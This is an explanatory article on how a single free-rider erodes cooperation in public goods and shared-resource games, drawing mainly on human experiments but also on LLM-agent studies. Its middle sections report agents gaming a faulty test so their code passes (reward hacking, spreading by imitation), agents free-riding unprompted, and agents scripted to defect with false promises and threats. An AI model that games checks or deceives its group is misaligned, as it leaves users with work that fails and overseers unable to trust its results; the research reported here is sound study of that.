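# How one defecting AI agent erodes cooperation in groups of people and AI agents

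## What does it mean for one agent to defect in a cooperating group?

A member of a group defects when it withholds what the others contribute, or takes more than its share of a resource the others are conserving, while still benefiting from their cooperation. Economists call such a member a free-rider, and social scientists have studied free-riding among people for decades. Most people cooperate as long as others do, so one persistent free-rider can make a group lose much more than the free-rider's own missing share. Some groups now include AI agents. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists customer service, content moderation and workflow management among the jobs for which organisations run several such agents together.

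### The public goods game

Researchers usually study the problem with a simple game played for small stakes. In a public goods game each player receives the same number of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all players, whatever each of them gave. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give each player a payoff of

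$$(e - c) + \frac{m \times T}{N}$$

Here *e* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *c* is the player's own contribution, *T* is the total that all players contribute, *m* is the multiplier and *N* is the size of the group. The first term is what the player keeps and the second is its share of the pot. The multiplier has to be greater than 1 so that the group as a whole gains from every token given, and less than *N* so that the giver gets back less than the token it gave.

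Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so that a token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player. If all four give everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one gives nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each share is 24. The defector still has its own 20 tokens and ends with 44. The same sum works for any number of defectors:

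| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each defector ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who gives a token loses 1 and gets back 0.4, whatever the others do. In a single round, a selfish player therefore does best by giving nothing, and four selfish players end with 20 each instead of the 32 each they would have had if everyone had given everything. With one defector, the contributors end with 24 each, which is still more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave. With two defectors, they end with less than 20. One free-rider is thus not enough to wipe out the contributors' gains from cooperating in a single round, but the group's reaction to the free-rider might be.

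When the game is repeated, what a player gives in one round can affect what the others give in later rounds. Suppose the other three will stop giving for good once anybody defects, and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Defecting gains a player 12 tokens now (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so defecting lowers a player's expected total if *p* is above one half. This threat fails if the players know which round is last. Selfish players will give nothing in the last round, because nobody can retaliate afterward. They then have no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first.

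People, however, typically start by giving a fair amount and give less as the rounds go by. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, explain that if some members reciprocate, even a selfish member has reason to give early, because this raises what the reciprocators give later. That reason weakens as the end approaches. In their experiments with groups that played a second game together, each extra token in the others' average first-round contribution raised a player's own second-round contribution by 0.73 tokens. Anderson, in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, found that players gave similar amounts in early rounds whether or not they knew which round would be the last, but gave more in later rounds when chance determined when the game ended.

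These reasons for giving only influence a player who responds to incentives. A threat can't deter an agent that will give nothing whatever happens. If the other three carry out the threat anyway, they reduce the defector's payoff from 44 to 20 and their own from 24 to 20 each.

### Taking too much

Fish stocks, forests and the atmosphere are what *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) calls common-pool resources, which many people can draw on and overuse can destroy. One person's use of a public good, such as public radio, takes nothing from anyone else, and a free-rider defects by leaving others to pay for it. A fish taken from a shared stock, however, can no longer breed or be caught by anyone else. A member that limits its catch while its neighbours do not may give up its share and still see the stock collapse.

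GovSim, a simulation for AI agents that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, has become a common test of this. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes one version. A pool holds up to 100 units, each agent names the amount it will take, whatever remains doubles (up to the limit of 100), and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. If four agents take 12 each, they leave 52, which grows back to a full pool, so they can continue indefinitely. If one takes 40 while the others keep to 12, they leave 24, which doubles to 48, and in the next round the same four demands add up to 76. The pool is empty after two rounds, even though only one agent took too much. A lone defector in the public goods game cannot cause this kind of collapse, because it can withhold at most 20 tokens a round and every round starts afresh.

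People also seem to behave differently when cooperating means not taking rather than giving. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, ran experiments with 704 participants in two versions of one game. In one version, the pool was empty and each of four members held 20 tokens to contribute. In the other, the pool already held 80 tokens and each member could withdraw up to 20. The payoffs were identical in both versions, at 32 each if everyone cooperated fully and 20 each if no one did. When they had to give, 64% of participants matched their cooperation to that of the others, but only 42% did when they had to refrain from taking. The share of free-riders was 17% in the giving version and 28% in the taking version. Neither pool regrew, so regrowth can't explain the difference. Results from contribution games should therefore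 be applied to shared stocks with some care.

### Conditional cooperators, AI agents and mixed groups

A conditional cooperator gives more when others give more. Fischbacher and Gächter identified conditional cooperators by asking 140 students in Zurich how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. The students' earnings could depend on any of their answers. Of the students, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders, who would give nothing whatever the others gave. Most of the rest would give more up to a point and then less, or fitted no pattern. On average, the students' contributions rose with the others' but were somewhat lower.

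An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It may read a file, write code, run it and pass the result to a colleague. In a game experiment, the researchers put the rules and the history of play into the agent's prompt, and its answer is its move. Whether such an agent is a conditional cooperator depends on the model and its instructions.

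In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied mixed human–AI groups of three people and one bot. They presented the bot to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. Earlier studies, mostly of pairs, had found that people cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines, an effect called the machine penalty. The bot followed one of three fixed rules: give everything, match the group's last average, or give nothing. Because it was a script and not a language model, the experiment provides evidence about how people respond to the bot's label and to a free-rider, but very little about how an LLM agent would play.

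An everyday example would be a support desk where three people and an LLM agent answer customers' questions. Whoever solves a new problem should add a note to a shared guide. A note takes ten minutes to write and saves everyone else time for months. The agent defects by reading the guide all day and adding nothing to it.

### What defection can mean for an AI agent

The agent at the support desk may be defecting because it was told to. Researchers often instruct agents to defect, because this lets them control who defects and how. Kulshreshtha and colleagues placed one uncooperative agent among four in GovSim and used a language model to draft several plans for it, each covering every round. Their system discarded plans that did not fit the intended behaviour or the rules, and scored the rest on fidelity to that behaviour, the defector's gain, difficulty of detection and persuasiveness. It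 then revised the highest-scoring plan after each round in response to the conversation. The six behaviours they tried were plain greed under polite language, false promises, threats, grabbing resources first, panic buying for fear that others will defect, and punishing members who break the rules. Punishment is an odd entry in a list of uncooperative acts, since much of the research on people treats it as a protection for cooperation. Experiments of this sort measure what a determined defector can do to a group, but not how often an agent would become one.

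An agent may also free-ride without anyone suggesting it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven LLM agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each round. Before each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The prompts set no goal. Agents running o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. One explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents running Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta without that training, gave 18.7 on average. The runs date from January to March 2025 and newer models have replaced both, so the figures are poor evidence about current agents. The prompt also told the agents that they were in a "public goods game", and they may have learned from economics textbooks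 that the self-interested choice is to give nothing, but the prompt did not tell them to make that choice.

An agent can also defect by breaking the rules of a task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. "Defection" fits more loosely here than in games with a shared pot and a payoff formula, but the cheating agent still gets its work accepted and leaves whoever later relies on the code worse off. This is probably closer than any token game to the way agents go wrong at work. At the support desk, the equivalent would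 be an agent that files blank notes because the software only checks that a note exists.

### Direct loss, withdrawal and imitation

Whatever the reason, a defection can harm the group in three ways. Direct loss is the harm the defector causes by failing to contribute or by taking more than its share, even if nobody else changes their behavior. In the example round above, each contributor loses 8 tokens and the defector gains 12, so the group loses 12 overall.

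Withdrawal happens when cooperators cut their own contributions because others gave less. Suppose the three contributors each go from 20 tokens to 10. The pot of 30 grows to 48, each share is 12, and each contributor ends with 22 while the defector ends with 32. The group total is 98, compared with 128 under full cooperation. Of the 30 missing tokens, 12 are direct loss and 18 come from withdrawal. The defector ends with exactly what it would have earned by cooperating, so withdrawal works as a sort of penalty, but it also lowers the contributors' earnings.

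Imitation happens when members copy a violation they have seen because it worked or appeared to be allowed. Among Vaid's agents, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. The teammate's cheating had not harmed them, so they had no loss to react to.

Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *Cooperation without punishment*, model the two responses separately in a simulation of 100 agents. Each agent has a threshold, the number of others who must have cooperated last time before it is likely to cooperate too. When fewer cooperate, the agent tends to stop giving, but its threshold doesn't change, so it will probably give again if enough others do. Agents also compare earnings with a randomly chosen member and may copy that member's threshold if the member earned more. An agent that has copied a free-rider's threshold no longer resumes giving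 when the others do. The simulation shows how the two responses differ, but not how common each is in real groups.

In practice the routes are easy to confuse. A conditional cooperator who expects the others to give nothing contributes zero, and so does a committed free-rider. Gächter and colleagues give this as their reason for measuring people's attitudes separately from their contributions. Similarly, a collapsed stock does not by itself show that anyone besides the defector stopped cooperating. The pool in the example above was empty after two rounds even though three of its four users cooperated fully.

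The distinction matters because each route calls for a different remedy. A group can reduce direct loss by limiting what one member can take or by replacing that member, but not by reassuring the others. Cooperators who have withdrawn would still give if they expected the others to, so it may help to let them talk or to show them that one member caused the low total. Members imitate what they see succeed, so the remedy for imitation is to change what the group accepts. At the support desk, replacing the agent with one that writes notes fixes the direct loss, but it doesn't correct a colleague who has already learned that blank notes are accepted.

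## How does one free-rider bring down a group of conditional cooperators?

When group members match the contributions they expect from one another, one member who gives nothing causes the others to give less, and their cuts then cause further cuts. Economists have measured how closely people match each other, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how fast contributions in such a group should fall. They still disagree about whether matching is the main reason contributions fall.

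### Measuring conditional cooperation

A player's contribution alone doesn't show how that player responds to others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this response with a version of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

In the four-player game described earlier, each player chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing what he or she would give for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20. A four-sided die then picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8, their average was 6, and the fourth member gave the amount he or she had written beside 6. If that amount was 5, the pot held 23 tokens.

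Any row could cost the player money, so players had a reason to answer honestly. A selfish player does best by writing zero in all 21 rows. The groups also played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation or encouraging others to give later. If a player understood the game, entries that rise with the others' average therefore show a willingness to match them.

Of the 44 Zurich students, 22 were conditional cooperators and 13 entered zero throughout. Another six roughly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens, then gave less as it rose further. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the average exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less, and only 12% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above it.

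The sample of 44 students was small, but later studies found similar results. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, with more than 7,000 participants in total, and classified everyone by the same criteria because the original studies had used different ones. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free-riding was frequent. Very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did, and these are the people who would keep contributions up when somebody defects.

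The exact shares vary between samples. Two more recent samples come from a twin study, *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, and a Munich experiment, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023).

| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% |
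| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| *Heritability of decisions* | 282 | 44% | 25% |
| Granulo and colleagues | 93 | 63% | 15% |

### Why contributions fall without a defector

Fischbacher and Gächter had their 140 students fill in the table and also play ten rounds of the ordinary game, in a new random group each time. In every round the students guessed what the others would give, and earned a little extra for guessing well. The average contribution started at 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round, and contributions declined in all six sessions.

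Contributions fell because the students only partly matched what they expected others to give, and the lower contributions then lowered their expectations. Fischbacher and Gächter showed this by first working out how expectations changed, then simulating the ten rounds. A student's new expectation was roughly a weighted average of the previous expectation (0.57) and what the others had just given (0.42), so one bad round lowered it only partway. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, so growing pessimism alone could not explain the decline. When the players followed the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the real sessions.

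On average, the students' tables came to about 1 token plus 0.425 for every token the others gave. If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. The actual decline was slower because expectations took time to change.

That average includes the free-riders' zeros, so it doesn't show on its own that contributions would fall without them. But only 23% of the students were free-riders, and leaving them out raises the average response to about 0.55 for each token. That is still far from full matching, and a group of such people would settle at a little under 3 tokens out of 20. This supports Fischbacher and Gächter's conclusion that free-riders speed up a decline that would happen anyway.

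### Adding one defector

A simple model shows how much difference one defector can make. It is only illustrative, since real people differ from one another and change their expectations gradually. Suppose that one of *n* members always gives nothing, and that each of the others gives *b* times what the rest of the group gave on average in the last round. For any one cooperator, the rest of the group consists of *n* − 1 people. One gives zero and the other *n* − 2 give the same amount, *x*. Their average is *x*(*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1), so the cooperators' next contribution is

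$$x_{t+1} = b \, \frac{n-2}{n-1} \, x_t$$

Suppose a group of four has one defector, who gives nothing, and three cooperators, who exactly match the average the other members gave in the previous round (*b* = 1). The cooperators' contributions fall by a third each round, from 20 tokens to 13.3, then 8.9, then 5.9. They keep falling because the average always includes the defector's zero, and each cut lowers the next average. Without the defector, the cooperators would keep giving 20 tokens every round.

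The table gives each cooperator's contribution in round 10, when everyone except the defector starts at 20.

| Group size | Exact matching, no defector | Exact matching, one defector | *b* = 0.8, no defector | *b* = 0.8, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 20 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 20 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

One defector therefore ruins cooperation in a small group of exact matchers but barely affects a large one. But if people match only 80% of what others give, most of the decline happens with or without the defector. The defector mainly makes it happen sooner. In a group of four with *b* = 0.8, contributions drop below 5 tokens in round 4 with a defector and in round 8 without one. An experimenter who looked only at the last round might conclude that the defector had little effect.

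In the model, a defector reduces contributions both directly, by giving nothing, and indirectly, by leading the others to give less. Over ten rounds in a group of four, the defector withholds 200 tokens, and the three exact matchers withhold another 423 of the 600 they could have given. In a group of 256, the cooperators withhold more in total, about 890 tokens, but this is less than 2% of what they could have given. The harm is spread over so many people that each would hardly notice it.

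### Matching the lowest contributor, or only a few neighbours

So far, everyone in the model responds to the average. If cooperators matched the lowest contributor instead, they would all give nothing from round 2 on, whether the group had four members or 256. Few people are likely to react so strongly, but a weaker version of this response still does a lot of harm. If each cooperator gives four fifths of the others' average plus one fifth of the lowest contribution, one defector in a group of 256 brings cooperators' contributions down from 20 tokens to 2.6 by round 10. Without the defector, contributions stay at 20 because everyone gives the same amount. For large groups, this is much more serious than partial matching because the decline is due to one member.

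Some evidence suggests that people respond to how unequal the others' contributions are, as well as to the average. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, 120 participants stated what they would give when the others' contributions were equal, moderately unequal or very unequal. Those who gave anything gave an average of 9.1 tokens when contributions were equal, 7.3 when they were moderately unequal and 5.8 when they were very unequal. A lone defector among full contributors makes contributions about as unequal as one person can, so the simple averaging model may underestimate how strongly the others react.

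Members can respond to the lowest contributor only if they know what each person gave. With aggregate feedback they see only the group total, and in a large group one missing contribution is hard to spot. Hiding individual contributions could therefore protect a large group from this reaction, but it also hides the defector from anyone who might want to intervene.

Members may also see only a few others' contributions. Suppose 256 people stand in a circle and each gives the average of what the two people beside them gave in the previous round. The defector's neighbours drop to 10 tokens in round 2 and to 4.9 by round 10. In round 10, the person five places away still gives 17.8, and the person ten places away still gives 20 because the effect travels only one place per round. Altogether, the cooperators give 78 fewer tokens in round 10 than in round 1, compared with 177 fewer when everyone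 responds to the whole group's average. Seeing only a few contributions therefore slows the damage but concentrates it on the people nearest the defector. If the game goes on long enough, all the cooperators end up giving nothing.

### The rival explanation: players learn what pays

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) argue in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* that many players are self-interested but don't realise at first that every token they give costs them money. These players start by guessing how much to give, then give less as they find that this earns them more. They think this learning causes more of the decline than disappointed cooperators do. Most experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because players see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned.

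Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested the effects of seeing one's own earnings and seeing others' contributions separately, with 616 participants in Lausanne playing nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Players who saw only their own earnings cut their contributions from 49% of their tokens to 18%. Those who saw only the others' contributions went from 47% to 29%. When players saw both, contributions fell 1.5 percentage points a round faster than when they saw only the others' contributions. This faster decline is hard to reconcile with the disappointed-cooperation account, because a player who understood the game could have calculated the earnings without being shown them.

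Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw the others' contributions than in groups that saw neither kind of information. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw neither kind, and the confidence interval runs from about half a point slower to 2.2 points faster. An effect at the upper end would be larger than the effect of adding earnings, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin go a little too far when they call the effect of seeing contributions small or negligible.

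The same participants also made the decision in a group with three computers that gave random amounts, so nobody else could benefit. Before the main game, 82% still gave something, and the average contribution was 8.2 tokens out of 20. Only 25% of participants knew that a player's most profitable contribution does not depend on what the others give. Asked about their motives with human partners, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes. The strategy method has a similar problem. Granulo and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, in which people filled in tables where their own contributions rose with the others', whether they were playing with humans or with computers.

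If players learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when their own choices have a clearer effect on those earnings. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure this as the share of the possible range of earnings that a player controls:

$$i = \frac{1-r}{(1-r) + r(n-1)}$$

Here *r* is what each player gets back from one token in the pot. The numerator, 1 − *r*, is what a player loses by giving a token, and *r*(*n* − 1) is the most the others can add to that player's payoff if each of them gives one. With four players and a return of 0.4, a player controls one third of the range of their own payoff. The rest depends on the others, and changes in their contributions make it hard for a player to see how much they lose by giving.

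Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games involving 17,940 participants. On average, contributions started at 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. They fell faster where players had more influence over their own earnings, as in smaller groups and games with smaller returns. The matching model also predicts a faster decline in smaller groups, but only because one defector makes up a larger share of a small group. Groups recruited at random should have about the same share of free-riders whatever their size, so the model doesn't explain this result.

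They also ran an experiment in which players didn't know that anyone else was involved. Each player put coins into a "black box" and saw how many came out, while the computer ran a public goods game among them. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where players controlled 43% of the range, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Where players controlled only 11% or 12%, contributions finished at just over 50%. Contributions can therefore decline a long way even when nobody is thinking about fairness or free-riders.

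### Replies to the learning explanation

Learning doesn't explain everything either. As Fischbacher and Gächter point out, contributions went back up when James Andreoni restarted the game in a 1988 experiment. Players who had learned that giving doesn't pay should have kept giving nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter also had players in half the sessions fill in the table after the ten rounds instead of before, and the answers were much the same. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite *The stability of conditional cooperation*, a 2020 experiment by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, as finding that people become less willing to match others as they gain experience.

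Some people keep cooperating after far more practice than a normal experiment allows. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games in pairs. In each round, a player earned more by defecting. Most learned to defect earlier and earlier, but a significant minority kept cooperating as long as their partner did. After hundreds of games, these cooperators are very unlikely to have been confused about the payoffs.

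Granulo and colleagues tried to remove the confusion. They told about half of their 93 participants that giving nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. These participants gave 7.5 tokens on average over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 among those who had only the standard instructions. The difference was not significant, and each half had about as many conditional cooperators. But with so few participants, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 3.4 tokens, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. It does show that people keep giving after someone explains that it costs them money.

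In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), players had to pass a quiz before playing. Afterwards, no more than 4% answered wrongly when asked how much to contribute to maximise their own earnings. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, drive contributions among humans, and that people who give to computers may be following a social norm. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the players in one of these studies still failed the other common test question, which asks whether the best contribution depends on what others give. They also cited an earlier study in which about 40% of 2,042 participants misunderstood the game after a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude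 that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, and that their players gave substantial amounts to computers.

The critics are probably right that a quiz doesn't remove the confusion. But as Burton-Chellew and Guérin themselves observe, someone who wrongly believes that the best contribution depends on what others give has a selfish reason to match them. Such a player would cut contributions after meeting a free-rider, much as a disappointed cooperator would. So evidence that people are confused or selfish doesn't rule out that a defector affects them.

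### What each explanation implies for a lone defector

If members withdraw because others give less, contributions should fall faster in a group with a defector than in a similar group without one. The difference should depend on what members can see and be larger in small groups. The damage should also be reversible, though removing the defector may not be enough. In the model, exact matchers who have fallen to 0.5 tokens stay at 0.5 after the defector leaves, since each gives only what the others gave. If the defector's replacement gave 20 tokens every round, the matchers' contributions would rise to 7 after one round and to more than 14 after three.

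If members are learning which choice earns them the most, the defector should matter much less. With a return of 0.4, a defector who withholds 20 tokens costs every other member 8 tokens a round, but each of them still loses 0.6 for every token they give. The defector might even help them learn this a little sooner, because someone who always gives zero adds no variation to the others' earnings. In a group of four, each of the other players then controls 43% of the range of their own possible earnings, as in a group of three, instead of 33%. Replacing the defector shouldn't bring contributions back, because the others would still know that giving costs them money.

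The learning explanation does allow for a larger effect when members can see each other's earnings. A contributor who ends a round with 24 tokens while the defector ends with 44 can learn from that one comparison that defecting earns more. In the games that Burton-Chellew and West collected, contributions generally fell faster when players saw what their groupmates earned. A lone defector would then lower contributions because others imitate it rather than because they withdraw their cooperation in response, though total contributions might look the same in either case.

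Contributions also fall by 2.4 percentage points a round in ordinary groups, so a decline in a group with a defector is weak evidence that the defector caused it. Researchers can test for the defector's effect by placing a selfish member in some groups but not others, giving all the groups the same information, and comparing what the remaining members contribute.

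## How much harm does a single free-rider do among people?

In experiments, groups with an uncooperative member usually cooperate less than groups without one, and the other members' reactions can account for half or more of the difference. But the damage is smaller than the saying about one bad apple spoiling the barrel suggests. Felps and colleagues (2006), in *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, take the saying to mean that negative people have a disproportionate effect on those around them. Read that way, it implies that a free-rider makes the others behave worse too, and that a bad example has more influence than a good one.

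### Selfish members in groups of three

In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2015) report the most direct test. They used the strategy method to identify selfish people and conditional cooperators, then formed groups with different numbers of selfish members. Because they decided who went into each group, they could be fairly confident that the selfish members caused the differences between groups.

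A 2009 draft of the study, *One Bad Apple*, describes groups of three who stayed together for 15 rounds. Each member had 20 tokens a round, and each token put in the pot paid 0.5 tokens to every member. If all three gave everything, each ended the round with 30. If one gave nothing, the two contributors ended with 20 each and the free-rider with 40. The contributors would also have had 20 each if nobody had given anything, so one free-rider wiped out their gain from cooperating. In the four-player game described earlier, contributors with one free-rider in their group would still have been 4 tokens ahead.

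De Oliveira and colleagues found that groups with more selfish members achieved less of the gain available from cooperation. Part of the loss came from the selfish members' own lower contributions. The rest came from conditional cooperators, who gave less when their group had one selfish member and less still when it had two.

The draft's figures come from a preliminary analysis of 102 people. Selfish members gave nothing in 67% of their decisions, and conditional cooperators gave nothing in 19%. Conditional cooperators' contributions closely followed what they expected the other two to give. In the main analysis, once those expectations were taken into account, the number of cooperators among the other two made no clear difference to what they gave. They seem to have reacted to low contributions rather than to selfish people as such. The draft describes the harm as gradual rather than all-or-nothing,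 and concludes that cooperators had much more influence as long as selfish members were not in the majority.

Contributions fell even in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. In the draft, de Oliveira and colleagues put this down to people reacting more strongly to disappointments than to pleasant surprises. But their evidence that bad examples have more effect than good ones is weak, because the difference they measured was tiny. Members cut their contributions by 0.07 tokens for each token by which the others fell short of expectations, and raised them by 0.05 for each token above expectations.

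### Does it help to know who is in the group?

De Oliveira and colleagues told some groups how many selfish members they contained. In the published study, this made no difference to the results. The draft had reported that it did, most clearly in groups of three conditional cooperators. These are the draft's average contributions in the first round, before anyone had seen what the others gave:

| Group | Members knew the composition | Members did not know |
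|---|---|---|
| Three conditional cooperators | 16.0 | 9.5 |
| Two conditional cooperators, one selfish member | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| One conditional cooperator, two selfish members | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Three selfish members | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The 16.0-token figure comes from only nine people. In a one-off round before they learned anything about their groups, they gave 13.8 tokens, while the 15 people in the other condition gave 9.5. About two-thirds of the gap between 16.0 and 9.5 tokens therefore existed before the information could have caused it, which makes the published result easier to believe.

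The right-hand column measures direct loss better, because the members in it knew nothing about each other and had nothing to react to yet. Groups with one selfish member gave about 4 fewer tokens in total than groups with none, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a selfish member reduces a group's giving by much more than this, most of the extra loss must build up over later rounds.

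*Making good cider out of bad apples* (Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) paired selfish people with each other. They gave slightly less when both knew the other was selfish, but the comparison was small, with ten people who knew and eight who didn't. On this evidence, a warning about a free-rider does little harm by itself.

### Two "bad apples" in a ring of eight

In a group of three, everyone deals with the free-rider directly, so the experiment can't show how far the harm spreads. In *Does Heterogeneity Spoil the Basket?*, Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2018) arranged people in rings of eight. Each person played a separate two-player public goods game with each neighbour, with 9 tokens for each game. Each token a person contributed paid them 0.6 in one game and 0.8 in the other.

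In some rings, the computer picked two people at random and lowered their returns to 0.4 and 0.6, which gave them more reason to keep their tokens. In other rings, the two people it picked had normal returns but never saw what their neighbours gave. Angelovski and colleagues called both kinds "bad apples" in an earlier version of the paper, although they were ordinary participants with a handicap. The others knew that two people in their ring had a handicap and what it was, but not where those people were. People in rings without bad apples gave an average of 3.48 tokens per game.

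| Average contribution per game | Two members with low returns | Two members with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The two members themselves | 2.22 | 3.01 |
| Their direct neighbours | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Everyone else | 3.38 | 2.74 |
| Whole ring | 2.86 | 2.75 |

On average, a ring with two low-return members gave 18% less than an ordinary ring. About half of that fall came from the low-return members themselves giving less, 43% from their direct neighbours, and only 6% from everyone else.

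The neighbours' share is probably mostly withdrawal, but they may also have given less because a token did a low-return partner less good. Another problem is that the ordinary rings used for comparison came from an earlier experiment with different participants. Comparing people within the rings that had a low-return member doesn't depend on that experiment. The computer assigned positions at random, and people next to a low-return member gave 0.61 tokens less than people farther away.

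In the study by Angelovski and colleagues, the harm took time to spread to games in which neither player was a bad apple. For the first eight rounds, contributions in these games were about the same as in ordinary rings. In rounds 9 to 12 they were clearly lower, at 2.95 tokens compared with 3.49. They were still lower in the last four rounds, but the difference was less certain.

The damage spread slowly partly because people mostly responded to each neighbour separately. Angelovski and colleagues estimate that if the neighbour on the left gave one token more, a person gave that neighbour about 0.28 more in the next round but gave the neighbour on the right only 0.07 more. By contrast, in the circle of 256 people described earlier, a cut on one side carried over fully to the other. People who can treat each partner differently limit the damage without meaning to. Seating the two low-return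 members side by side also helped slightly, partly because together they then had two other neighbours instead of four.

The rings with uninformed members fit the saying less well. Contributions fell by 21%, yet the two uninformed members gave more than anyone else in their ring. The drop in their own contributions explains only about 16% of the fall. Angelovski and colleagues think the neighbours took advantage of people who couldn't notice. That would not be withdrawal, because the uninformed members had not let their neighbours down. Someone who knew only that these rings did worse might have blamed the uninformed members.

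Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do All "Bad" Apples Taste the Same?* that people, unlike apples, know that others in their group may be rotten. They may make allowances for a member's handicap or try to profit from it.

### Lone wolves and opt-out defaults

*When Lone Wolf Defectors Undermine the Power of the Opt-Out Default* (Ferguson, Shichman and Tan, 2020) studied defectors who emerged on their own. Its 213 participants played 22 rounds of a game about organ donation in fixed groups of three. A player lost 0.4 points for being on the donor register, and each registered player improved the others' chances of getting a transplant. In the opt-out version, everyone started each round on the register and could leave, while in the opt-in version, everyone started unregistered and could join. Each group played 11 rounds of each version.

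Members of some groups chose without seeing what the others did. In the remaining groups, members saw how many others were registered and could respond before the round ended, though each could change status only once. Ferguson and colleagues call a person who leaves first under opt-out a "lone wolf" and a person who joins first under opt-in a "good shepherd".

Registration was about 5 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in when choices were hidden, but about 9 points lower when they were visible. People also followed each other more closely under opt-out. If a group's share of registered members was 10 points lower at one step, it tended to be about 6 points lower at the next under opt-out, compared with about 4 under opt-in. This supports the idea that people copy a defector more readily than a cooperator, and is stronger evidence for it than the small difference in de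 Oliveira and colleagues' draft.

It is less clear how much harm a lone wolf does. One person's departure directly removes a third of the group's possible donors. Others may leave in response, but some of them may have been about to leave anyway. Many participants left at the first step, before they could have seen anyone else leave, so some of the "lone wolves" probably weren't alone. Under opt-out, registration was about 7 points lower in groups with visible choices than in groups with hidden choices, but the confidence interval runs from 20 points lower to 5 points higher. The experiment's evidence that one defector ruins an opt-out system is weaker than its evidence that visibility affects the two defaults differently.

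Those who followed a lone wolf may have been selfish players rather than disappointed cooperators. In Ferguson and colleagues' model, even a selfish player should stay on the register if leaving would prompt the others to leave. Once somebody else has left, that reason weakens and leaving becomes the better choice. A single defection can therefore end the cooperation of selfish people who had stayed only to keep the others in.

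### A defector from one's own group

*Social categorization and threat of ostracism* (Ouwerkerk, 2004) reports that people in a public goods problem tend to follow a single uncooperative person more than a single cooperative one. This tendency was stronger when the uncooperative person belonged to their own group than when that person was an outsider, and weaker when the group could exclude members.

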